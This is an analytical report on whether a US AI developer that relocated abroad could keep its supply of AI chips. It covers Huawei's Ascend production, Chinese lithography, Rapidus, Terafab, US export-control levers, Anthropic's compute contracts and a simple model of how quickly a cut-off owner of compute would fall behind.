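The planned 750,000 Ascend 950PRs would need 1.5 million good dies. Making them would take about 2,200 wafers a month at a 40% yield, or 4,400 at 20%, both well within even Nikkei's estimate. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors and accelerators for other Chinese designers such as Cambricon, so Huawei cannot use all of their capacity. Logic dies are probably not Huawei's only constraint, and memory may be a tighter one.

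### Huawei's accelerators against Nvidia's

Huawei publishes specifications for its accelerators but few production figures. TechNode (2025) reported that analysts at Mizuho expected it to ship 700,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025. According to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, a Bloomberg report that year implied about 300,000 of the 910C and described plans for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Those numbers included dies already in stock, and many of Huawei's older dies came from TSMC through Sophgo. Past sales of Ascends therefore overstate what China could make by itself.

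The table compares the chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses. The specifications come from the makers, except for the 910C's speed and bandwidth, which come from Mizuho.

| Accelerator | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
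| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 (training figure) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

On this measure, one Rubin matches about 17 Ascend 950s. The gap is probably smaller for longer number formats, since Nvidia built Rubin to be especially fast with four-bit numbers. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investment newsletter Convequity, puts the 950 level with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That seems generous to the 950 on raw speed, although the 950DT has more memory than an H100. The 950 scores below the 910C, so Huawei appears to have given up some arithmetic speed to get a die that SMIC can make.

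Huawei links many chips together to make up for some of their weakness, but the larger system needs more electricity, more networking and more of the chips that are in short supply. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, Huawei claimed at a product event that customers have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from the 910C. It also claimed that its next chip, the Ascend 960, will have twice the performance and be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

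Chinese developers' behaviour is better evidence. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but it and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). They have good political reasons to use Huawei's chips for everything, so their continued use of Nvidia's suggests that Ascends are still considerably worse for training.

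### Memory, tools and software

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can no longer sell China their latest high-bandwidth memory. Huawei says it designed the memory for the Ascend 950 itself, but it has given little detail about production. China's main hope for making such memory at home is CXMT. The company forecast revenue of at least 265 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, more than eight times as much as a year earlier, and a profit of over 130 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months*. CXMT credits this partly to a worldwide shortage that has pushed up memory prices. The profits could pay for a lot of new equipment, but they come from ordinary DRAM and do not show that CXMT can make high-bandwidth memory in volume. According to press reports in 2025, it was sending customers samples of HBM3, two generations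 behind the HBM4 in Rubin.

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching, deposition and cleaning. Bernstein estimates that they have over a quarter of their home market. Goldman Sachs expects China to spend $44.3 billion on fab equipment in 2026, so that share would be worth roughly $11 billion a year. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the source for Goldman's figure, also reports that the memory maker YMTC is moving towards fabs equipped mainly with Chinese tools. About half of YMTC's equipment came from American suppliers before Washington restricted the company in 2022. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition. But KLA mainly sells inspection machines, so Applied Materials and Lam Research would be a tougher comparison.

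Lithography is much further behind. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had delivered its first five immersion DUV machines by July 2026, and chipmakers are testing them for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The company reportedly plans to make about 20 in 2027. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 and that Aishengna's machines depend on foreign parts, mostly Japanese. At 20 machines a year, China would need at least 17 years to match the 340 or more DUV machines already in its fabs, nearly all of which it bought abroad.

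SMEE claims more success with a simpler kind of machine that does not use water. It says several have run on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers and helped to make more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But the AI Futures Project says SMEE has sold mainly packaging machines and almost none for the demanding steps inside a fab. SMEE has an interest in claiming success, and no independent count appears to exist.

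China is also weak in chip-design software. In 2023 Huawei said it and its partners had developed programs for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, well short of what an advanced accelerator needs. Chinese designers therefore still rely on the American programs that Washington restricted in 2025.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, partly with components from old ASML equipment. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

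The optics are the hardest part, because the project cannot get mirrors like those that Zeiss makes for ASML. The light source is also a problem. A Shanghai start-up has shown a separate EUV source that it says is 90% Chinese, but the source produces only 15 watts, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's first machines for volume production used about 250 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine with this one might print test patterns but would be too slow for volume production.

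A first chip would also be a long way from mass production. ASML shipped demonstration EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC did not use EUV for 5-nanometre chips until 2020. The AI Futures Project considers the Chinese prototype roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008. It adds the 12 to 14 years ASML needed from that point and estimates that China would reach mass production with EUV in 2037 to 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of the whole industry's effort, gives 2038 to 2044. The two methods together give 2032 to 2038 for DUV machines good enough for large-scale 7-nanometre production.

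All these forecasts rest on the history of one company, ASML. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked, has hired people who used them and doesn't need a commercial case for every investment. It could also be slower, because ASML worked with Zeiss, Trumpf and the world's best chipmakers. The DUV forecasts start from an earlier Chinese prototype, so Aishengna's deliveries are a reason to bring them forward somewhat. UBS, cited by TrendForce, expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines within two to five years. But making many 28-nanometre machines is easier than making ones fit for 7 nanometres, and UBS thinks EUV is unlikely within a decade.

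### Did the controls slow China down or help it?

Defenders of the export controls say the controls have kept China years behind. The most direct evidence comes from China's EUV project. Two people with knowledge of it and a third source, none with an obvious reason to flatter American policy, told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. SMIC's dependence on repeated DUV exposures also supports the claim, because the company would have bought EUV machines if the Dutch had allowed it. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that even SMIC's 7-nanometre chips came from stockpiled ASML machines, not from Chinese advances in lithography.

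Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers they could never have won otherwise. Their best example is YMTC, which turned to local tools after losing its American ones. Their case is also supported by Chinese toolmakers' growing market share and by SMIC's sales within China, which have risen from 86.2% to 90.8% of its revenue in a year. Industry observers quoted by the Global Times now consider the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. The newspaper is state-owned and has reason to discourage further controls, but the shift may be irreversible for tools that Chinese fabs have already tested and installed.

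It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. China was funding domestic substitutes long before 2022, and Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow. The history of lithography suggests that foreign supply holds domestic suppliers back. While Chinese fabs could buy from ASML, they had little interest in SMEE's machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had "ever dared" to switch one on in its fab, according to the AI Futures Project. If the MATCH Act stops ASML's remaining sales, Chinese fabs will have to seriously try Aishengna's machines.

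Some predictions that the controls would fail came too early. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) called it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing, soon after Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. Three years later, SMIC's best process is still in the 7-nanometre class. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues instead that DeepSeek and others have kept up by using chips more efficiently. But efficient AI models are little evidence that China can make the chips, and DeepSeek's continued use of Nvidia chips for training weakens the argument further.

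The two sides are partly describing different effects of the controls, which have probably set China back several years in advanced chips and sped up its purchases of local tools for easier manufacturing steps. The second effect could eventually outweigh the first if Chinese toolmakers use their new income to catch up in lithography. But a relocating developer would need accelerators within months, so only the chips that China can make now would help it.

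### Whether a relocating developer could buy from China

China has very few AI chips to spare. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight supplies of components, and has admitted that it cannot keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects severe shortages in 2027 and thinks they will last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to World Journal's *中芯：AI算力供不應求 2027半導體產能非常緊缺*. A developer would need about 7 million Ascend 950s to match a one-gigawatt data centre containing 400,000 Rubins. Huawei would take more than nine years to make that many at the rate it planned for the 950PR in 2026.

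Beijing might still make room for a smaller order. It backs a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, and Huawei has explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. A famous American developer running on Huawei's Ascend chips would be a far better advertisement than sales in either country. No such deal is public, so its terms are guesswork, but Beijing could ask the developer to keep its computers in China, share technical work with Huawei or follow Chinese rules on what its models may say. It could also stop deliveries later. China has already held back rare earths and Nexperia's chips during disputes, so the developer would depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

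The developer would also have to adapt its software. Most AI developers write their fastest code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Ascends use Huawei's CANN. Common frameworks translate much of the ordinary code, but engineers have to rewrite and test the parts that matter most for speed. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released its V4 model in April 2026, and V4 now runs well on Ascends. A large American developer could probably do the same with that kind of help, especially if it already used Google's or Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. Training a new leading model on Ascends would be riskier, since Chinese developers still mostly avoid doing this.

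American law is a further obstacle. BIS has warned against using Ascends, and the EAR forbids dealing in goods when one knows that a violation has occurred in connection with them. BIS does not appear to have punished a foreign company for using an Ascend so far, but it could easily decide to punish a developer that had left the United States. Any American employees or subsidiaries would make it easier to enforce the law against the developer.

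Buying Huawei's Ascend chips would also weaken the developer's defence against being put on the Entity List. The committee would have a much stronger case for listing a company that paid Huawei and helped it make its chips better for training than one that had only moved to London. The host government might also object. Britain has ordered its telecoms companies to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, so welcoming a data centre full of Huawei's accelerators would be awkward.

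## Rapidus and the cost of a new leading-edge factory

China has working fabs and experienced engineers but cannot buy EUV machines. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, can buy them, and it has IBM's 2-nanometre process and a lot of state money. But it had never made a chip, and four years after its founding it has yet to begin commercial production. Nobody is trying to stop Rapidus, so its troubles show how hard it would be to start a new leading-edge fab even without an American embargo.

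### From founding to an AI chip

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022. IBM had announced a 2-nanometre process the year before but had no fab of its own for mass production, and the two companies became partners in December 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026), Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn the process. About 80 of them later returned to Japan to transfer it to the new fab in Chitose, Hokkaido.

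| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Construction begins in Chitose |
| December 2024 | ASML delivers the first EUV machine |
| April 2025 | The pilot line starts |
| July 2025 | Rapidus shows working 2-nanometre transistors |
| Early 2026 | The first customers receive a design kit |
| Summer 2026 | Rapidus reportedly misses its target for working memory cells |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Planned start of production, now only for standard chips |
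| April 2028 or later | Planned start for high-performance AI chips |

The missed target concerns SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Each SRAM cell usually needs six closely matched transistors, and a processor can have hundreds of millions of cells. If a chip had 100 million cells and each had a one-in-100-million chance of failing, only about 37% of chips would have no faulty cells. Designers add spare cells to replace faulty ones, but the failure rate still has to be tiny. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) therefore describes working memory cells as a much greater challenge than the transistors Rapidus showed in 2025.

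Rapidus is at least several months behind schedule and has trouble keeping dust out of its cleanrooms, according to press reports relayed by Hardwareluxx's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung*. DonanımHaber's *Japonya'nın 2 nm çip hedefi tehlikede* notes that some of the anonymous sources for those reports think the company will succeed, but perhaps several years late. Rapidus would not discuss the technical details.

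Rapidus postponed its AI chips in December 2026, though it gave a different reason. A spokesperson said that customers' requirements were rising as AI advanced, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Nikkei report that the design kit for chips for cars and robots should be ready in early 2027 and the one for AI data centre chips around 2028. A designer that gets its kit in 2028 still has to lay out its chip, order masks and wait for the first wafers, so Rapidus looks unlikely to make large numbers of AI chips before 2029, seven years after it was founded.

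Rapidus would be big enough to supply a single AI developer. It plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. At the starting rate, it could make the 13,000 wafers for a one-gigawatt data centre in a little over two months if every die worked. But Tom's Hardware reported that in July 2026 Rapidus had no customer committed to a large order, although it was talking to more than 60 companies and had quoted preliminary prices to about ten. The Japanese government is also paying for chip-design projects at Fujitsu and IBM Japan, and Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus* links these projects to the search for customers.

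### Who pays for it

Rapidus expects to invest a total of ¥7 trillion (about $45 billion), according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). It had earlier estimated that preparing for mass production alone would cost about ¥5 trillion. CNA puts state backing so far at $15 billion. The industry ministry plans to raise that backing to more than ¥3 trillion (roughly $19 billion) by March 2028, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026).

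Private investors have been much more cautious. In February, Rapidus (2026) announced ¥167.6 billion from 32 companies, about 2% of the total. Most of these companies are its founders, its likely suppliers or Japanese banks. Jiji Press' *Japan's Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (2025) reports that the company hopes to raise ¥1 trillion privately and that the government plans to help it borrow more than ¥2 trillion by guaranteeing the loans. In return, the government has a veto over major decisions and can convert its shares into a controlling stake of about 60% if the company does badly.

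The whole programme would still cost less than TSMC's capital budget for 2026. A leading AI developer with a rich host government could probably raise that much money, but it would have more trouble speeding up the work.

### Why more money saves little time

Buildings and machines are the easiest part to speed up. Rapidus had connected more than 200 machines by June 2025, 21 months after construction began, and exposed its first wafer with EUV light about three months after the EUV machine arrived, according to a company statement reprinted by Design & Reuse. EUV machines usually arrive a year or more after a fab orders them, but a buyer can pay for a better place in the queue. However, Rapidus will need at least 27 months to get from its first working transistors to its first commercial chips, longer than it took to build and equip the fab.

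Engineers spend most of that time adjusting hundreds of steps that affect one another. If a wafer takes four months to go through a fab, a team that changes an early step may wait months to learn whether the finished chip works, so it can complete only about three full rounds a year. A company with more money can run more experiments at once, but its engineers still need the results of one round to design the next. Rapidus hopes to shorten the wait by processing wafers one at a time throughout the line and feeding data from each into AI models. It had not published a yield by July 2026, so outsiders can't tell how well this works.

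Samsung's record suggests that experience helps less than one might expect. It began making chips with this type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides, in 2022. More than three years later, industry sources cited by TrendForce (2025) still put the yield of its 2-nanometre process at only 55–60%.

Few people know how to make leading-edge chips at high volume. IBM can teach Rapidus its process, but it developed that process in a research centre and has never run it at high volume. TSMC has that experience, but in 2023 it still delayed its first Arizona fab by a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. A new chipmaker could try to hire TSMC's engineers, but many would have to leave Taiwan for a company that might fail.

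Besides a working process, customers also need a design kit, which describes what the fab can make, and libraries of tested circuits, such as memory blocks and the links between a processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The companies that sell these circuits have to redesign each one for the new process and test it in silicon. They want to see customers before they do that work, but customers want the circuits to be available before they order. A relocating developer could break this deadlock by promising to buy the fab's output, but its next accelerator would then depend on a process with no track record.

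The fab would still produce only logic dies. Rapidus is setting up a pilot line for packaging in Chitose, but the company does not make HBM. Kioxia, one of its founders, makes flash memory, which is too slow to replace HBM. Rapidus's customers would have to buy HBM for their accelerators from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

A host government could get a modern fab with much less risk by inviting TSMC to build one. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, began mass-producing older types of chips in December 2024, and its second is due to make 3-nanometre chips around 2028. But TSMC would face the same American threat whether its fab was in Kumamoto or Taiwan.

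### What Rapidus still needs from American companies

Rapidus depends on the United States even more than TSMC does, because its process comes from IBM. It has also worked with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to prepare their design software for its chips. Rapidus plans to install ten EUV machines, according to Notebookcheck's *Rapidus aims to mass produce 1.4 nm chips in 2029*, and each will need a light source from San Diego. Many of its other machines almost certainly come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Even a Rapidus fab with only Japanese machines would probably make chips that met the direct product test, because IBM's process is American technology.

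Turning away a relocating developer would hurt Rapidus more than TSMC, because Rapidus badly needs a large customer. But Rapidus would lose nearly everything if it defied the US government, because it could not finish tuning its process without IBM and the toolmakers. Fujian Jinhua lost its suppliers at about the same stage and stopped production within months. The Japanese government's veto also covers technology partnerships. The government would be unlikely to risk a project of this size, or its relations with the United States, for one foreign AI company.

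### Terafab, an AI company's own factory

AI companies have considered making their own chips because they expect TSMC and Samsung to expand too slowly. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. By October, according to Reuters, OpenAI had dropped plans for its own fabs for the time being because of the cost and time required, and was working with Broadcom and TSMC on a chip instead.

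Elon Musk has gone further with Terafab, a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. He announced it in March 2026 with a reported cost of $20 billion and said it would make logic and memory chips and package them in one building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. By May, a SpaceX filing in Grimes County, Texas, put the cost at $55 billion, rising to as much as $119 billion, Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports. Musk eventually wants to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, which Bernstein's analysts estimated would cost $5 trillion to $13 trillion.

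Terafab's staff asked the usual equipment suppliers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, for prices and delivery dates, in one case on a holiday Friday with an answer due on Monday, according to Banker's *Мъск се цели в революция при чиповете с проекта Terafab* (2026). They also asked Samsung for help. An established chipmaker has little reason to train a competitor when it could sell it chips, and Samsung instead offered to make more chips for Tesla at its own Texas fab.

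Intel is providing its 14A process, the generation after 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) also lists ASML and KLA as suppliers and says Terafab is talking to about ten South Korean equipment companies. ASML will reportedly deliver the first EUV machine in mid-2027, more than a year after Terafab began asking for quotes. Musk wants volume production by late 2028 but admits the date has "big error bars".

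That schedule is optimistic, since a leading-edge fab usually takes at least three years from planning to volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Memory is the weakest part of the plan, because it would take up 700,000 of the million wafers and Terafab has not named a company that will provide the process to make it. Musk's companies are still buying from Nvidia and plan to have a cluster of 440,000 Rubin GPUs by mid-2027.

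If Terafab works, its owners will depend less on TSMC, but they will still need an American manufacturing process and American machines. Relying on American suppliers is reasonable for a factory in Texas, but a developer that had moved abroad would have to ask those suppliers for faster deliveries while the US government was telling them to refuse.

### What self-sufficiency would cost

A whole supply chain costs far more than a fab. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that making every major region self-sufficient in chips at 2019 levels of demand would take about $1 trillion of upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The association represents American companies that sell worldwide, so it had an interest in making self-sufficiency look expensive.

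The estimate is out of date. World chip sales nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, so scaling the figure up in proportion would give about $2 trillion. The industry can raise that much over time. In 2024 the same two organisations projected that companies would invest about $2.3 trillion in fabs by 2032, even without trying to make each region independent.

China's experience suggests that such estimates leave out the hardest part, which is getting EUV machines. The 2021 study put the upfront cost of Chinese self-sufficiency at $175 billion to $250 billion. At their 2026 rate, Chinese fabs would spend that much on equipment alone in four to six years, and they have been spending heavily for several years. They still cannot buy or make a production EUV machine. The comparison is rough because some of that money went on ordinary capacity, but a country can spend the estimated amount without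 becoming self-sufficient.

### What a company would have to replace

A chipmaker seeking independence from the United States could try either to escape the foreign direct product rule or to survive an embargo. Escaping the rule would require removing nearly every trace of listed US technology. To survive an embargo, the chipmaker could keep its old American machines as long as it could repair them and buy new machines from other countries. This is easier, but it still requires a substitute at every layer of the chipmaker's supply chain, and most of the substitutes contain American parts or come from fabs that use American machines.

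| Layer | American supply today | Nearest non-US supplier | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom | Huawei, or the developer's own engineers | Huawei's chips are far slower than Rubin; a new design takes years |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens EDA's US-developed programs | Empyrean and Huawei's partners (China) | No proven full set of programs for leading-edge chips |
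| Manufacturing process | IBM's at Rapidus, Intel's at Terafab | TSMC, Samsung | Excellent processes, but both companies developed them on American machines |
| Lithography | Cymer's light source in ASML's EUV machines | Nikon, for DUV only | Nobody sells an EUV machine without American parts |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron; ASM International (Netherlands) | Strong in many steps but not all, and the best machines use some American parts |
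| Ion implantation (adding atoms that change how silicon conducts) | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Nissin Ion Equipment, Sumitomo Heavy Industries (Japan) | Smaller suppliers; a fab would have to retune its process for their machines |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | Lasertec, Hitachi High-Tech (Japan); Nova, Camtek (Israel) | Each covers part of KLA's range |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | SK Hynix, Samsung | Competitive products, but their fabs need American machines |
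| Advanced packaging | Amkor | TSMC, SPIL (Taiwan) | Both use American deposition and inspection machines |

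## A US developer that moves abroad, worked through

If a developer left the United States, the US government could interrupt its supply of all accelerators except the few that Huawei can spare. How much that would hurt the developer depends on how many accelerators it owns, where they are and how fast its rivals grow. Redwood Research thinks it would hurt enough to keep every leading US developer in the country.

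### The argument in steps

Redwood Research has in mind a developer that leaves in order to end the US government's power over it. Its argument about chips runs roughly as follows:

1. To become independent, the developer must get its chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the government's reach. If it keeps renting from American cloud companies, the government keeps its hold.
2. Accelerators are subject to the EAR, and moving them out of the country is an export even if nobody sells them. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress.
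3. The developer could not move its chips secretly. Smugglers often handle a few thousand at a time, while a leading developer would have to take millions out of a small number of well-known data centres.
4. It could not afford to leave them behind, because most of the compute that leading developers use is probably in the United States.
5. A developer with data centres abroad would still need replacements and new chips. The government could stop manufacturers from supplying them by threatening the manufacturers' American equipment and software.
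6. To escape that threat, the developer would need a completely new supply chain, which is prohibitively difficult to build.
7. Without enough chips it would fall behind, unless it was extremely far ahead when it left.
8. The government would be willing to do all this.

The essay describes three obstacles besides chips. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president could declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then freeze the company's assets and block its foreign transactions. The company would also lose American banks and investors, along with any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Redwood says taking the model weights abroad would be illegal too. That probably overstates current law, because BIS dropped its special rule on weights in November 2026.

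The second premise describes a power that the government has not yet used. A developer that owned GPUs in Texas could ship them to a data centre near Lyon today without a licence, so BIS would have to issue an order to stop the shipment. The fourth premise is the least certain. Redwood says in a footnote that it found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is.

### Who owns the compute, and where it is

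Who owns the chips is better documented than where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that cloud partners own "virtually all" of the computing capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use. The two developers rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, all of which are American. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. xAI was the only independent developer that owned most of its compute, and SpaceX has since bought it.

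Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026. The contracts named in it total roughly $782 billion to $807 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Headquarters | Hardware | Amount | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | US | Google TPUs, on lease | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery |
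| Google and other TPU providers | US; others not named | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimated) | Deliveries in 2028–2031 |
| SpaceX's AI division | US | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
| Google | US | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 |
| Amazon | US | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | US | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 |
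| Nscale | UK | Nvidia Rubin GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 |
| Lambda | US | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | 2034 |
| AMD | US | AMD accelerators | Over $20 billion | Not stated |

Nscale is the only named supplier based outside the United States. Its contract is less than 6% of the total, and it still needs Nvidia to deliver the GPUs. Anthropic is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. But leasing from Broadcom leaves Anthropic just as exposed to a US government order as contracting with Amazon does.

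The known sites are also in the United States. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says the leased TPUs are reportedly going to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. These are only some of the sites, and nobody seems to have published a full split between the United States and other countries. Still, Redwood's guess that most of the compute is in the United States looks right, at least for Anthropic.

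A departing developer would have trouble finding another compute provider large enough to supply it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI was then using around 10% to 15% of the world total. To replace that without those five companies, it would have needed between a third and a half of the compute that everyone else owned, including CoreWeave, xAI and the Chinese cloud companies.

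### From the announcement to the foundry

If a Delaware company that rents nearly all its compute announced that it would become a French company headquartered in Paris, the US government would probably act in roughly the following order.

| Step | New legal act needed | Closest precedent | When the developer would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | None | Officials' request that Anthropic withdraw Fable, June 2026 | Within days, as lenders and investors reacted |
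| Orders to cloud providers | Yes: a sanctions order, or a new licence requirement | US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Within hours or days |
| Orders to chip sellers | An Entity List entry or licence letters, under existing rules | Huawei, 2019 | At the next delivery |
| Pressure on foundries | Usually none beyond the listing | TSMC and Huawei, 2020 | Months later |

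The developer could not move secretly or immediately, because shareholders would have to approve the move and hundreds of employees would have to decide whether to go. Redwood compares the news to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. BIS could put the new French parent on the Entity List as soon as it existed.

Orders to cloud providers would do the most damage but have the weakest basis in export-control law. The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, and BIS had earlier advised that renting out compute was not an export. An emergency order under IEEPA would fit better, because it can forbid Americans to provide services to a named foreign person. When the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, a French judge, Nicolas Guillou, lost his accounts with Amazon and PayPal, among others. His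 case is a useful precedent for American technology companies cutting off a citizen of an allied country on orders from Washington, though Amazon would lose far more money by cutting off Anthropic, which has promised it at least $110 billion.

Cloud providers could act very quickly. Dey, Dastin and Thomas report that when Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos in June, it asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", and Amazon announced the change the same night. Shutting out the developer itself would be no harder technically, although in this case the request came from Anthropic rather than the government.

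If Anthropic were cut off, it might still have to pay for the computing capacity it lost. According to Reuters, Anthropic told investors it expected to spend $518 billion with six partners, and about 80% of that either can't be cancelled or is owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A government order might excuse a cloud company from providing the service, but whether it would also excuse the customer from paying depends on contract terms that are not public. SpaceX could end its deal with Anthropic without an order, because either side can do so on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

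The third step is legally simpler. Once the French parent was on the Entity List, Nvidia and AMD would need a licence for every accelerator they sold it, and so would a foreign cloud company buying chips on the developer's behalf. Huawei is a good precedent, except that a foreign manufacturer could no longer keep supplying the listed company for a year, as TSMC did.

Washington would therefore need to pressure TSMC only if the developer had its own chip design or another company was buying chips for it. A developer that rented all its compute from American companies would already have lost it. For OpenAI and Anthropic as they are today, the threat to foundries matters mainly because it would stop them from starting again.

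### How fast an owner would fall behind

A developer that owned its accelerators and had them abroad would be in a much better position. Nobody could switch them off by cancelling a contract, but some would fail each year, and its rivals would keep buying. Suppose that it has the same compute as a rival on the day of the cut-off, that a share f of its chips fails each year, and that the rival's compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years,

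relative compute = ((1 − f) / g)^t.

With f = 5% and g = 2.5, the developer has 0.95 / 2.5 = 38% of its rival's compute after one year.

| Years after the cut-off | Share of its own chips still working (f = 5%) | Relative compute, g = 2.5 | Relative compute, g = 4 | Relative compute, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 38% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 90% | 14% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 86% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

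The middle value of g is closest to recent experience. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, and the prospectus shows similar growth, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If a dollar also buys more compute each year, compute grows faster than spending, so 5 is plausible. A value of 2.5 would mean that growth had slowed considerably.

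Failure rates are harder to estimate. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory over 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing 6% of its chips a year to GPU faults alone, or 9% including memory faults. Technicians can fix some faults, so 5% is a reasonable estimate for a company that can get parts and repairs, which would be difficult for a listed developer.

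But the failure rate f makes little difference. If g = 2.5, the developer would fall to 6.4% of its rival's compute after three years with no failures, and to 4.8% with 9% annual failures. It falls behind because its rival keeps adding compute, even though its own machines go on working.

This also answers one objection to Redwood, that the location of today's hardware soon won't matter because new hardware will far outnumber it. That claim is correct and weakens the fourth premise. At g = 4, a fleet that equalled a rival's in 2026 would be less than 6% as large as the rival's in 2028, wherever it was located. But the developer would then depend almost entirely on future deliveries, which makes the fifth and sixth premises more important.

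If a developer owns only a share s of its compute and rents the rest from companies that obey the order, the result becomes s × ((1 − f) / g)^t. If s is zero, the result is zero from the first day. A developer that owned a tenth of its compute would drop to 10% immediately and to 2.4% after a year at g = 4.

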